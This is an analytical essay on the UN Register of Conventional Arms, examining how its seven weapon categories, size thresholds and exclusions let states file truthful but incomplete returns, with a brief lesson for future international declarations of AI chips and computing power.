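# Category definitions and size thresholds in arms registers: what they leave out, and lessons for AI declarations

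## What does an arms register ask states to count?

An arms register is a standing scheme under which states report how many weapons they hold or trade, sorted into a few defined categories. The United Nations runs a global one, the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms ("the UN Register"), which the General Assembly set up in December 1991. It covers conventional weapons such as tanks, aircraft and warships, and leaves nuclear, chemical and biological arms to other agreements. Governments voluntarily submit their figures once a year, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes them in a database.

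*Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024) traces the idea of an arms register to debates in the League of Nations in the 1920s, after which little was done with it until the Gulf War of 1990–91. That war persuaded governments that a build-up of advanced conventional weapons can itself help cause a conflict. The resolution founding the UN register passed by 150 votes to none, with two abstentions.

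The resolution assumes that states that cannot see what their neighbours are buying tend to guess, and that they may guess too high and arm in response. Regular figures should make such misjudgements rarer and give early warning of a build-up. A review group of government experts, whose report the United Nations (2001) reprinted in an information booklet on the Register, stressed that the scheme was a confidence-building measure and not a control mechanism. The Register sets no ceiling on imports, so a state can import a thousand tanks and remain in good standing as long as it reports them. Because the Register produces only information, anything its categories miss detracts from its purpose.

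### What a return contains

A return is one state's report for one calendar year, due by 31 May of the following year. The standard form has separate sheets for exports and imports. Each line gives the category of weapon, the other state in the deal and the number of items. Two more columns record the country of origin, if it is not the exporter, and any intermediate location. A final "Remarks" column has room for the model and comments. A minimal return needs only the category, the other state and the number.

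A state that traded nothing in the categories should send a "nil" report, because otherwise it is unclear whether the state had no trade or just didn't report it. In its yearly request to governments, UNODA (2026) also offers a "rolling" nil report, which stays valid for three years if the state plans no imports or exports in that time.

Governments have never agreed on a common definition of a transfer. Under the working guideline, a transfer depends on title and control as well as movement, which the United Nations booklet illustrates with a battalion stationed abroad. If the battalion's government sells the battalion's tanks to the host country, both states report a transfer, although no tank has moved. If that government instead ships 20 more of its own tanks across the border to the battalion, neither state reports a transfer. The figures therefore record changes of ownership between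 states and are a poor guide to where weapons are.

Besides transfers, a state might disclose its military holdings (the weapons its armed forces already possess) and its procurement through national production (the weapons it buys from its own factories). The Register's founding resolution asks for data on transfers more firmly than for the other two. The General Assembly *called upon* states to supply data on imports and exports, which the resolution's annex lists as "requested". It only *invited* them to add whatever information they had available on holdings and national production, pending an expansion of the Register. States may send this background material in any form they like, and they may ask the UN not to publish the figures.

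The expansion has not happened. In its resolution of December 2025, which UNODA quotes, the General Assembly still asked for data on holdings and national production only from states "in a position to do so", and only voluntarily. A country can therefore answer the basic request in full by disclosing the new tanks it imports and none of those it builds for itself. Wezeman and colleagues call this focus on importing states discriminatory, though they found that South East Asian states, mostly importers, did not think it harmed the Register's wider goal.

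For the reporting years 1992 to 1998, 47 governments took up the invitation to send data on holdings at least once, and 29 sent data on national production. The Secretary-General's report of July 2020 (United Nations, 2020) had holdings data from about a third of the 31 governments that had reported by then. China had sent figures for exports and imports only, and Russia for exports only.

### The seven categories, plus one

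The General Assembly requests data on seven kinds of weapon:

- battle tanks
- armoured combat vehicles
- large-calibre artillery systems
- combat aircraft and unmanned combat aerial vehicles
- attack helicopters and their unmanned equivalents
- warships
- missiles and missile launchers

Each category has a short technical definition, which each state's own officials apply. Wezeman and colleagues note that all seven definitions leave some room for interpretation. They do not think this is a serious problem, since a state in doubt can always report more.

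Since 2006, the UN has asked states for data on trade in small arms and light weapons, which range from pistols to portable missile launchers. In 2016 it adopted the "seven plus one" formula, which gave these weapons nearly the same status as a full category. They still have a separate section of the form, and the 2025 resolution again asks for the data from states "in a position to do so".

### What a total shows and hides

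A state that imports 10 tanks of one type and 15 of another from the same supplier meets the minimum requirement, Wezeman and colleagues explain, by reporting 25 items in the battle tank category. In a starker example from the United Nations booklet, a state exports six missile launchers and 500 missiles and enters "506", because launchers and missiles share a category. That return is complete under the rules, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the buyer received six launchers or 400, which makes a large difference to how many missiles the buyer could fire at once.

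A return of this kind is an aggregate report, which gives a total for each category without types, units or locations. Totals show a sudden build-up, such as a jump in a country's tank imports from 20 one year to 300 the next, which is what the founders of the Register wanted neighbours to notice. But they leave out nearly everything about quality, such as how old the weapons are, what range they have and whether they still work.

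Argentina's return for 2019, printed in the United Nations' 2020 report, shows how much detail is lost when a state reports only totals, because Argentina itemised its holdings without being required to. It lists 76 aircraft under combat aircraft, but only 16 are attack aircraft, all of them French-built Super-Étendards. Another 18 are anti-submarine or maritime patrol aircraft, and the remaining 42 are trainers, transports and general-purpose aircraft, including Cessnas. It also lists 38 warships, one of which is an icebreaker. A neighbour who saw only "76 combat aircraft" and "38 warships" would have badly overrated the country's strength, even though its government was trying to be open. Even the itemised list does not show which brigade has the tanks or where it keeps them.

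Many states report more than the minimum about their transfers. According to the United Nations booklet, 15 of 24 exporters gave types or models in the "Remarks" column for 1992, and 22 of 23 did so for 1998. Among importers, the figure rose from 26 of 38 to 41 of 41. But the column is optional, so each government decides how much detail to give on each transfer.

### Who reports

According to UNODA, 175 states have reported to the Register at least once, but far fewer report in any one year. More than 90 governments reported for almost every year of the 1990s, but UNODA counted only 71 reports in 2024 and 75 in 2025. (Its yearbook for 2024 gives 65 for that year, probably because some returns came in late.) In December 2024 María Jimena Schiaffino, the Argentine diplomat who had just become chair of the latest expert review, said participation was at its lowest level since the Register began.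 Her remarks are in *Group of Governmental Experts*, the record of the session opened by Ebo (2024).

Making reports legally binding does not seem to solve this. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its members to report their arms imports and exports every year, but Stohl and Bramlett (2024) found in *Annual Reports 2023* that only 65 of the 112 states with a report due had sent one by early October 2024, four months after the deadline.

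Low turnout reduces the Register's coverage less than might be expected, because the largest exporters report fairly steadily and a deal becomes visible if either side declares it. UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade. The 2001 booklet was more careful, referring to the great bulk of the trade *in the seven categories*. That qualification matters because high coverage of the listed weapons gives no information about the unlisted ones.

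### Category, threshold and exclusion

A definition can leave a weapon out in three ways.

The choice of categories is the first limit on what a register counts. A register lists certain kinds of items and leaves out all others, however large or numerous. Unarmed refuelling aircraft let fighters and bombers strike much farther from home, but they are not combat aircraft and fit none of the Register's other six categories, so a state could buy fifty of them and still truthfully file a nil report. The experts who reviewed the Register in 2000 considered adding such aircraft but could not agree.

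A threshold is a measured limit, such as calibre, tonnage or range, below which a state need not report an item of a listed kind. The missile category covers rockets with a range of at least 25 kilometres, so a state could leave out thousands of rockets that fly 24 kilometres, even if they are nearly the same weapon as one that flies 25.

An exclusion removes a type of item by name, whatever its size. The missile category excludes ground-to-air missiles, except shoulder-fired ones, whose launchers are now listed separately. A truck-mounted air-defence missile with a range of 200 kilometres is therefore not counted, but a ship-based surface-to-air missile with the same range is, because under the United Nations booklet's interpretation "ground-to-air" covers only land-based missiles.

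The booklet also excludes incomplete equipment from the Register, so a tank that crosses the border as a kit of parts is, strictly speaking, not a reportable transfer. The importing state may list the tank under national production once its own workers have assembled it. But states are only invited to report national production, so the tank can lawfully go unrecorded.

These distinctions matter because a remedy for one kind of gap does not close the others. Lowering the minimum missile range from 25 kilometres to 10, for example, would bring in many short-range rockets but no truck-mounted air-defence missiles or refuelling aircraft.

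### Leaving things out without lying

None of the omissions described so far involves a false statement. By contrast, a state that imports 25 tanks, which plainly meet the definition, and declares 15 has made a false report. Failing to report at all is a separate problem, and so are honest mistakes, which a state may correct at any time. Wezeman and colleagues observe that it is not uncommon for states to leave out certain transfers or part of the minimum data, and a return alone seldom shows whether they did so carelessly or deliberately.

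Some rules also let governments withhold items that do fit the definitions. Under Article 13(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty, which Stohl and Bramlett reproduce, reports "may exclude commercially sensitive or national security information". A state that uses this clause breaks no rule, but it must choose to withhold information about a particular deal, whereas no official has to make that choice about an item the definitions leave out.

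For transfers, the Register has a rough check against false figures, because the importer and the exporter can both declare the same deal. If the importer declares 15 tanks and the exporter 25, anyone can see the mismatch, and other states can ask about it. A mismatch proves little by itself, because the experts of 2000 found that returns often disagreed for innocent reasons, chiefly that governments differ over what a transfer is and when it takes effect.

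That check cannot detect omissions that the rules allow. The exporter and importer apply the same definition, so both leave out the same 24-kilometre rockets and their returns match. No second state reports on a country's military holdings, so even a false figure may go unchallenged unless another source contradicts it.

An AI declaration would be a state's report of its AI chips, computing clusters and large models under some future international agreement. Like an arms register, it would depend on decisions about which things to list, above what size and with what exceptions. A government could answer every question truthfully and still hold a great deal of computing power in forms it did not have to declare.

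## Which parts of a military fall outside the UN Register's categories?

How much a truthful return can leave out depends on the wording of seven short definitions. The United States attached them to its return for 2018, the US Department of State's *Report of international conventional arms transfers* (2020). Governments have since widened category V, which now takes in armed helicopter drones as well as crewed attack helicopters. UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems* gives the new wording. A group of experts reviewed the Register again in 2025, and UNODA's list of categories still has the same seven headings. In condensed form, the definitions are:

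| Category | What counts |
|---|---|
| I. Battle tanks | Armoured fighting vehicles of at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with high mobility and protection and a high-velocity, direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm |
| II. Armoured combat vehicles | Armoured cross-country vehicles that either carry a squad of four or more infantry or have a built-in weapon of at least 12.5 mm or a missile launcher |
| III. Large-calibre artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of at least 75 mm that hit surface targets mainly by indirect fire |
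| IV. Combat aircraft and drones | (a) Crewed fixed-wing aircraft designed, equipped or modified to attack targets, including their reconnaissance, electronic-warfare and air-defence-suppression versions; (b) uncrewed fixed-wing aircraft designed, equipped or modified to attack targets |
| V. Attack helicopters and drones | (a) Crewed helicopters with anti-armour or other air-launched weapons and an integrated fire-control and aiming system, including their reconnaissance and electronic-warfare versions; (b) uncrewed ones with the same weapons and aiming system |
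| VI. Warships | Armed military vessels and submarines of at least 500 tonnes; smaller ones only if they can launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 km |
| VII. Missiles and launchers | (a) Rockets and missiles with a range of at least 25 km, and purpose-built launchers that no other category covers, but no ground-to-air missiles; (b) shoulder-fired air-defence systems |

Indirect fire means firing shells or rockets in an arc at a target the crew cannot see. A fire-control system links a helicopter's sights, computer and weapons. A warship's tonnage is its displacement, the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship.

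The two aircraft categories have no measured limits. An aircraft counts because of what it is designed or equipped to do, whatever its size, speed or range. The Register therefore sets some limits by measurement and others by purpose, and the two methods leave out different things.

### Land forces

A vehicle that falls below one category's threshold may still be counted in another. A 15-tonne vehicle with a tank gun is too light to be a battle tank, but it counts as an armoured combat vehicle because its gun is far larger than that category's 12.5 mm minimum. The experts who reviewed the Register in 2016 noted this overlap when they considered a proposal to drop the 16.5-tonne limit for battle tanks (United Nations, 2016). The limit moves light tanks from one total to another, which may mislead a reader about how many tanks a country has, but it does not exclude them from the Register.

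Some armoured vehicles fall outside every category. A scout car with a crew of three and a 7.62 mm machine gun, for example, carries too few soldiers and too small a weapon to count. The 2016 group also examined a proposal to add vehicles for reconnaissance, command and electronic warfare (jamming or intercepting enemy signals), along with recovery vehicles that tow away damaged tanks, tank transporters, amphibious vehicles and armoured bridge-layers. The proposal described these as force multipliers, which make other weapons more effective, or as means of force projection, which let an army fight farther from home. An army that expects to attack across rivers needs bridge-layers as much as tanks, but it could double its number of bridge-layers without changing any figure in its return.

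Category III also leaves out guns that fire directly. The crew of a towed anti-tank gun aims at a vehicle it can see, so even a 100 mm gun of this type arguably does not deliver "primarily indirect fire", as the category requires. It cannot count as a tank or an armoured vehicle because it is not self-propelled. Anti-aircraft guns are excluded because their main targets are not on the surface. Mortars below 75 mm are too small for Category III but count as light weapons, although the UN's request for reports on those is weaker.

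The artillery category also excludes ammunition. A state could import a million artillery shells without having to report them to the Register, though in a long war the supply of shells may matter more than the number of guns. The Arms Trade Treaty took its list of weapons from the Register and has much of the same problem. *ATT Scope* (2026), a statement by the Control Arms coalition of campaign groups to a meeting of the treaty's members, points out that the list has never covered grenades, military explosives, or rockets and bombs that are not part of a missile system.

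### Aircraft

Category IV includes reconnaissance and electronic-warfare aircraft only when they are versions of combat aircraft. A fighter that carries cameras instead of bombs therefore counts, but an airliner fitted with a large radar and used to direct air battles does not. An air force would probably rather lose several fighters than one of these airliners. Refuelling and transport aircraft are also excluded because they were not built to attack. The 2016 experts considered adding aircraft for reconnaissance, command, electronic warfare, refuelling and parachute drops, but the only change they recommended to the seven definitions was to write armed drones into category IV.

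The clause on drones is narrower than the one on crewed aircraft, which also covers reconnaissance versions. It therefore excludes unarmed surveillance drones, even when the same manufacturer sells an armed model with an identical airframe. The Register also excludes primary trainers unless they are designed, equipped or modified for attack.

The Register's definition of an armed helicopter requires an integrated fire-control and aiming system as well as weapons. A transport helicopter with a machine gun in its doorway lacks that system, so it does not qualify, even though it can put a dozen soldiers behind enemy lines. In 2016 the experts reviewed a proposal to add helicopters used for troop transport, mine-laying, target-finding, communications and command, but the Register still covers these helicopters only if they meet the definition's weapons and aiming requirements or are versions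 of helicopters that do.

### Ships and sea drones

A navy's supply ships and tankers are outside category VI at any size if they carry no arms. The definition also excludes armed vessels under 500 tonnes unless they have long-range weapons. A 450-tonne gunboat with cannon and missiles with a range of 20 kilometres is not covered, and neither is a small submarine with torpedoes that have a range of 15 kilometres. Such vessels may be minor craft for a state with a long ocean coast, but a few dozen gunboats could be most of a navy in a narrow sea or among islands. The 2016 group considered lowering the limit to 150 tonnes and reducing or removing the range condition.

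Even a threshold of 150 tonnes would be far too high for the newest kind of vessel, uncrewed boats and submarines. Three researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, collected public information on 60 military programmes for such vessels in 17 countries (García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom, 2025, *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*). Almost half of the vessels could carry weapons, including mines, torpedoes and missiles. Most displaced 10 tonnes or less, and none with a known weight exceeded 500 tonnes. They generally failed the alternative test too, because they lacked missiles or torpedoes with a range of 25 kilometres.

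These vessels are already used as weapons. The UNIDIR researchers verified 43 attacks by armed sea drones between 2019 and 2024, with one in 2019 and at least 22 in 2024. All but two took place in the Black Sea or the Red Sea. The researchers warn that their data are incomplete, partly because states do not systematically report transfers of such craft, so the gap in the Register also makes it harder to measure its effects.

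García García and colleagues put four options to the 2025 experts. The mildest was to ask states to mark a vessel as uncrewed if it already met the definition of a warship. By their own figures, this would have covered almost no vessels. The other options were to lower the limits, give sea drones a subcategory with its own limits, or create a new category for them. The heading of category VI on UNODA's list is still "Warships". The Arms Trade Treaty still had a similar gap in August 2026, when Control Arms (2026) noted in its summary of papers for that month's conference that uncrewed maritime systems fell outside the treaty.

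### Missiles and air defence

The 25-kilometre minimum range excludes nearly all anti-tank missiles used by soldiers and many air-to-ground missiles. The Register may therefore count an aircraft but not its main weapon. The Reaper, a large American drone, falls under category IV as an armed uncrewed aircraft, but the Hellfire missiles it usually carries have a range well under 25 kilometres. A state that buys ten Reapers and a thousand Hellfires would therefore have only the ten aircraft to report.

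The Register excludes ground-to-air missiles, so it leaves out whole air-defence batteries, which in some armed forces are almost a separate branch. No category covers the radars that guide these missiles either. A neighbour trying to judge the balance of forces would want to know about the batteries, because an army that can protect its tanks from air attack is freer to attack with them. This counts against defending the exclusion on the ground that such weapons protect territory and threaten nobody.

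Shoulder-fired missile systems are the exception, but they are only partly covered. According to the notes attached to the US return, a state should report a complete system or a separate grip-stock, the reusable part that launches the missile, but need not report missiles that arrive without one. A country that already owns a hundred grip-stocks can therefore import several thousand missiles for them and report none.

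Some newer weapons can't be measured in any of the units the Register uses; a laser that burns through drones, for example, has no calibre. Control Arms lists such directed-energy weapons, along with autonomous weapons, among those that may fall outside the Arms Trade Treaty, depending on how each state interprets the categories.

### Attack drones and loitering munitions

Small drones are the hardest case for the present wording because they share features with both aircraft and the weapons aircraft drop. A loitering munition, or one-way drone, circles until it finds a target, then crashes into it and explodes. The UNODA page on uncrewed systems describes these weapons and quotes the definitions of categories IV and V, but it does not assign loitering munitions to any category, so governments have to decide for themselves.

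A one-way drone that carries a warhead 40 kilometres fairly clearly falls under the missile definition, which includes remotely piloted vehicles that have the characteristics of missiles. If the drone flies to a programmed point with no pilot at all, it is hard to distinguish from a small cruise missile. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter of the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that advances in guidance, propulsion and payloads are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles.

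A loitering munition with a range of 10 kilometres is too short-ranged for the missile category. It might still belong in category IV, which has no minimum range, but only if it attacks "by employing" a weapon. On one reading, the built-in warhead is a weapon that the drone employs. On another, the drone is itself the weapon, and an aircraft has to carry something separate in order to employ it. Both readings seem defensible, so a government could report every such munition it imports as a small aircraft, or report none because it regards them as small missiles.

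Whether the Register covers a drone also depends on whether it has fixed wings or rotors. Suppose a fixed-wing drone and a four-rotor drone each drop the same grenade from the same height. The fixed-wing drone qualifies under category IV as an uncrewed aircraft that attacks with bombs. The four-rotor drone has to meet the stricter helicopter definition, which requires an integrated fire-control and aiming system, and a cheap model with a camera and a release hook probably does not. The drones' military use does not justify this difference, which arises because experts first wrote the definitions for jets and attack helicopters and later extended them to drones.

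Many armed drones also begin as civilian goods. UNODA notes that armed drones range from purpose-built military systems to commercial drones fitted with explosives. A state could import 100,000 hobby drones, none of which counts as a weapon at the border, and fit them with explosives in its own workshops. At most, it would then report them under national production, as with the tank imported as a kit of parts.

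### The United States return for 2018

The American return is unusually complete, so it shows how the definitions work in practice. It reports holdings and national procurement as well as exports. It lists exports separately for each buyer, and the export column below adds them up.

| Category | Holdings | Procurement | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 6,169 | no row | 172 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 17,420 | 70 | 73 |
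| Large-calibre artillery | 6,090 | 15 | 127 |
| Combat aircraft (crewed) | 3,742 | 58 | 32 |
| Armed drones (fixed-wing) | no row | no row | 2 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,071 | 30 | 139 |
| Warships | 274 | 9 | 2 |
| Missiles and launchers | 6,476 | 1,130 | 986 |
| Shoulder-fired air defence | no row | no row | 7 |

The United States reported its holdings as seven totals, with nothing in the description column. There is no row for armed drones, although the country exported two Reapers to Britain that year and flew many more itself. The aircraft row is labelled "IV. (a)", which covers only crewed aircraft, so its total of 3,742 appears to exclude drones. The holdings also omit shoulder-fired missiles, although the United States exported seven grip-stocks to Sweden. These omissions break no rule, since the United States did not have to report any holdings, but a reader could easily mistake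 the seven rows for a complete answer.

The totals also don't show how much equipment they leave out. The return contains no figure for all American military aircraft, and the United States flies hundreds of tankers and transports that no category covers. For helicopters, a rough lower bound is possible. The US Army alone had roughly two thousand Black Hawks, its standard troop carrier, so the declared 1,071 attack helicopters cannot include them all. If that figure covers only attack helicopters in the ordinary sense, the category leaves out nearly two Black Hawks for every helicopter it counts, as well as heavy transports and trainers.

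#### What one threshold does

The artillery exports show how the calibre limit affects what a state has to report. Of the 127 pieces, 82 were 155 mm howitzers, 12 were truck-mounted rocket launchers and 33 were 81 mm mortars. The Register's calibre limit used to be 100 mm, and experts recommended the present 75 mm in 2003. Under the old limit, the United States would have had 94 pieces to report from the same exports, 26 per cent fewer.

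The loss would have varied by buyer. Iraq received 46 pieces, of which 28 were mortars, so its total would have dropped to 18. Lebanon received five mortars and no other artillery, so it would not have appeared in the category at all. The limit makes a large difference to the count but a much smaller one to the firepower covered, because a 155 mm shell weighs roughly ten times as much as an 81 mm mortar bomb, and the Register counts either weapon as one.

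In the light weapons section of the same document, the United States lists 80 more mortars, all with a calibre of less than 75 mm, for Iraq, Kenya, Niger and the Philippines. These figures are not strictly comparable with those for the seven main categories, because the United States reported authorised exports for small arms and light weapons but actual deliveries for the main categories. They still show a substantial trade just below the 75 mm threshold, which is visible here only because the government chose to fill in another form.

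#### How much discretion remains

Several entries are in the American return because officials read the definitions generously. Of the 139 exported "attack helicopters", 39 are designated as attack models, and 80 are OH-58Ds, small scouts that can carry missiles. Another eight, for Australia, have no type listed. The remaining 12 belong to the Black Hawk family: six S-70s for Brazil, two SH-60s for Spain and four UH-60Ms for Tunisia. The SH-60 is a naval version that can carry torpedoes, so it fits the definition well enough. The UH-60M is a utility helicopter that ordinarily carries troops. Armies can arm it, and perhaps Tunisia's were armed, but the return does not list their equipment, so a stricter official could have left them out.

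In the same document, the United States appears to define attack helicopters more broadly for its exports than for its holdings. If every Black Hawk counted as an attack helicopter, the American total would have to be at least twice the 1,071 reported. There may be a good explanation for the difference, such as different equipment on the exported aircraft or different offices compiling the two tables.

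The armoured vehicles raise a similar doubt. Of the 73 exported, 43 were M577A2 command post carriers and two were amphibious command vehicles, so more than 60 per cent were vehicles from which officers direct other units. The 2016 experts had discussed adding vehicles equipped for command and control, which suggests that many governments did not think the definition already covered them. Under a strict reading that excludes these vehicles, the United States might have reported 28.

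The only two "warships" the United States exported were coastguard cutters, one for the Philippines and one for Viet Nam. Both were several times heavier than the 500-tonne threshold. Whether a ship built mainly for policing and rescue is "armed and equipped for military use" is a matter of judgement, and the United States decided that these were. It also entered 360 AGM-154Cs for Saudi Arabia as missiles, more than a third of the items in that category. The AGM-154C is a winged bomb with no engine that glides to targets well beyond 25 kilometres away. An official who insisted that a missile must propel itself could have argued for leaving out all 360.

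These choices made the return more informative, and they support the view of Wezeman and colleagues that loose definitions do little harm when a state wants to be open. But a state that does not want to be open can use the same loose definitions. Two governments could also export identical goods, apply the definitions in good faith and publish quite different totals. A reader who saw only the totals could not tell whether the governments had exported different arms or interpreted the definitions differently.

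### Ninety per cent of what?

UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the global arms trade, which is hard to reconcile with such a long list of omissions. The 2016 experts gave the same figure, as a share of the world's international transfers of conventional arms. Neither document includes a calculation or a source, so the figure's meaning depends on what its users understand by "the arms trade".

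The 90 per cent figure is believable if it refers to trade in the seven categories. Participation figures in the UN's 2016 report fit UNODA's explanation that the largest exporters report steadily. The number of states reporting imports fell from an average of 42 a year in 2008–2011 to 27 a year in 2012–2015, while the number reporting exports held steady at about 31 a year. The Register mainly lost reports from importers, and exporters' reports could still show what those states had imported.

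The estimate is very hard to accept if the arms trade means all military equipment that crosses borders. That total would include air-defence batteries, transport and refuelling aircraft, radars, ammunition, engines and spare parts, none of which the seven categories cover. As an illustration, if listed weapons made up 60 per cent of the whole trade, a register that captured 90 per cent of them would capture 54 per cent of the trade. Nobody can calculate the real share without knowing the size of the unlisted part, and the Register collects no data on it.

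The word "volume", which UNODA uses, does not specify a unit of measurement either. Counting items would give odd results. American exports in the seven categories for 2018 come to 1,540 items, of which 993 are missiles, launchers and grip-stocks, while the two cutters are about 0.1 per cent. If small arms were included, the 74,861 pistols and revolvers that the United States authorised for the Philippines would outnumber everything else on the list by nearly fifty to one. Counting money would give more weight to ships and aircraft, but the Register does not cover prices. An index of military value would require judging what each weapon is worth in battle, and a total without types gives little basis for that judgement.

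The figure was also around 90 per cent in 2016, after a year in which 54 states had reported, and it has not changed even though participation is now higher. This could be because the large exporters are a stable group, or because an old estimate is being repeated. Either way, it is safest to treat 90 per cent as a rough statement about major exporters and listed weapons.

Even a perfect record of trade would miss the weapons that countries make for themselves. The 2016 experts examined a proposal to request data on national production on the same basis as data on imports, but it has not been adopted. In 2018 the United States reported buying 58 combat aircraft and nine warships from its own industry, and exporting 32 crewed combat aircraft and two warships. If it had left the procurement table blank, the nine ships would have gone unrecorded, but the Register would have covered the same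 share of the arms trade.

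## Why were the lines drawn there, and why do they move so slowly?

The General Assembly set out the Register's seven categories in an annex to its resolution of December 1991, drawing on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty), which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact had signed a year earlier. The treaty capped the heavy weapons each alliance could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. It counted tanks that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and had a gun of at least 75 mm, and artillery of at least 100 mm. The Register started with the same figures, took over the treaty's five kinds of weapon, and added warships and missiles.

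### What the first lines were for

The CFE negotiators wanted to make a surprise attack or a large invasion harder, so they chose weapons an army needs to take ground. The same idea appears in the United Nations report of 2016, which records one view in that year's expert group that the Register's seven categories consist of weapons "indispensable to offensive operations". On that principle, it makes sense to count tanks but not air-defence missiles.

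The principle is hard to apply consistently. An attack can depend as much on a refuelling aircraft as on the fighters it supplies. The experts of 2000 debated whether weapons could be called offensive or defensive. According to the United Nations report of 2003, they recognised that any such distinction must allow for differences in military doctrine. In practice, this lets each government decide for itself which weapons are offensive. In 2016 other experts objected that the Register exists to reveal destabilising build-ups, whatever the characteristics of a particular weapon.

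A more practical reason for measured limits is that officials can check them. The 2016 group noted that governments compile their returns from sources such as customs, the security forces and the arms industry. An official can look up a gun's calibre or a ship's displacement, but would struggle to decide whether a transport aircraft is a "force multiplier". The CFE Treaty's negotiators had good reason to prefer features that its inspectors could see or measure, and the Register inherited those features even though it has no inspectors.

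A short list also makes reporting less work, which matters because the scheme is voluntary. In 2000, the experts asked whether adding support equipment would complicate reporting and discourage governments from taking part.

Finally, the major powers had to accept the result. The expert groups that review the Register work by consensus, so any member could block a change. In both 2003 and 2016, all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) had an expert in the group, and in 2003 so did India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran. A diplomat who served on the 1997 group wrote in an Acronym Institute article that the Register's main obstacles were conceptual and political.

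The founders did not expect the first lines to last. In 1991 the Assembly asked for a report on the "early expansion" of the Register to include further categories and data on holdings and national production. In 2003 the experts reaffirmed the goal of early expansion.

### What the reviews have changed

Groups of experts met in 1994, 1997 and 2000 and discussed the Register's scope at length, but agreed on no changes. The 2003 group was the first to change the scope, and it made two changes for quite different reasons.

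The 2003 group lowered the artillery limit from 100 mm to 75 mm, which is why 81 mm mortars appear in returns such as the American one for 2018. Every earlier group had discussed the calibre. The 2003 group seems to have acted because of Africa, where armed forces had made wide use of 81 and 82 mm mortars in recent wars and where governments reported less than anywhere else (3 of 53 for 1998 and 17 of 53 for 2001). At a workshop in Accra in 2002, West African states had suggested lower limits for artillery and warships to make the Register more relevant to them. The 2003 group also considered going down to 35 mm, but that would have blurred the border between artillery and light weapons.

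The group's other change was to add shoulder-fired air-defence missiles, out of concern about terrorism. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, wrote in his foreword that reporting would help keep these missiles out of terrorists' hands. That aim has little to do with a state's capacity for offensive operations, and the group said that the addition "should be treated as an exception". This wording presumably reassured governments that nobody would cite it as a precedent for adding larger air-defence missiles, which remain excluded.

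In 2006 the next group lowered the limit for warships from 750 to 500 tonnes. This was a modest step compared with the limits the 2003 experts had discussed, which were 400 and 150 tonnes for surface ships and 50 tonnes for submarines. No group has changed a numerical limit since.

Armed drones took longer. The 2006 group first discussed them, and the 2009 group continued the discussion. In 2013 the experts asked governments to report armed drones under the existing categories for combat aircraft and attack helicopters, which required no amendment. The 2016 group then added fixed-wing drones to the text of category IV. It considered doing the same for helicopter drones in category V, but noted that there was little evidence of anyone transferring them. That test is awkward because the Register is one of the places where such evidence would appear. Category V gained a clause on drones in 2022,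 sixteen years after the first discussion.

The latest review, in 2024 and 2025, changed none of the definitions. The United Kingdom, which had an expert in the group, described the outcome to Arms Trade Treaty members in March 2026, and the *ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) summarises its account. The experts reaffirmed that a system counts if it meets a definition, with or without a crew. They treated warships as a priority because small uncrewed vessels fall below the limits. But they produced "no concrete outcomes". In December 2025, General Assembly resolution 80/28 kept the weaker form of request for data on small arms, holdings and national production.

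### Proposals that keep coming back

Most of the ideas that failed in 2016 had already failed in 2003. The table compares what the two groups discussed but did not adopt.

| Equipment | 2003 group | 2016 group |
|---|---|---|
| Support vehicles | Reconnaissance, electronic-warfare and recovery vehicles; tank transporters | The same, plus command, amphibious and bridge-laying vehicles |
| Artillery | Limit of 35 mm | Limit of 35 or 50 mm |
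| Support aircraft | Command, refuelling, transport and parachute-drop aircraft | Command, refuelling, parachute-drop, reconnaissance and electronic-warfare aircraft |
| Support helicopters | Target-finding, communications, command, mine-laying and transport | The same, plus reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Surface warships | Limit of 400 or 150 tonnes | Limit of 150 tonnes |
| Submarines | Limit of 50 tonnes | Limit of 150 tonnes |
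| Missiles | Ranges under 25 km; ground-to-air missiles | Lower range limit or none; ground-to-air missiles |

According to the British account, the 2025 group was still divided over refuelling and mine-laying platforms and over how to treat ground-to-air missiles. Experts have therefore spent a quarter of a century debating whether to add refuelling aircraft without reaching agreement.

Some of these proposals raise drafting problems. Many guns of 35 or 50 mm fire directly at targets the gunner can see, so lowering category III's limit alone would either miss them or end the category's focus on indirect fire. The 2016 group raised both this point and the overlap with light weapons. Refuelling aircraft present no similar difficulty because they are large, few and easy to recognise, so the obstacle to including them must be something other than drafting.

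Small arms show that many states may report a type of weapon before it has its own category. The 2016 experts noted that successive groups had discussed small arms for 16 years. By then 88 states had sent data on these weapons at least once, and in 2015 more than half of all returns included some. The group still did not recommend an eighth category, and instead recommended the "seven plus one" formula as a trial.

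The delay was partly due to how few governments replied when asked for their views. In 2013 the Assembly asked governments whether states were staying away from the Register because small arms were not a main category. Over the next two years, only China, Germany, Jamaica, Lebanon, Qatar and the European Union replied. Some experts then treated the small number of replies as a reason to wait for the results of a new questionnaire.

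### The case against widening

The most respectable objection to adding categories is that each new one leaves fewer states able to send a "nil" return, and the rest have to collect data instead. Turnout depends heavily on these returns. In 2007, about 60 of 113 reports (53 per cent) were nil returns. In 2012, the worst year for turnout in that period, 13 of 52 (25 per cent) were. The drop in nil returns therefore accounts for about 47 of the 61 reports lost, or more than three quarters.

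However, no group widened the seven categories between those two years, so something else drove these states away. The objection is also stronger for some additions than for others. If small arms were added, many states could no longer file nil returns, since nearly every country imports rifles or pistols for its army, but adding refuelling aircraft would affect hardly any, because so few states buy them.

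Supporters of widening predicted the opposite, that a more relevant Register would attract more reports, and this has not held up well either. The 75 mm limit was meant to benefit African states, but their reports fell from 17 in 2003 to an average of five a year in 2008–2011 and one a year in 2012–2015, with none in 2015. Perhaps the change was too small to matter to governments whose main concern was rifles. Whatever the reason, participation figures are weak evidence for either side.

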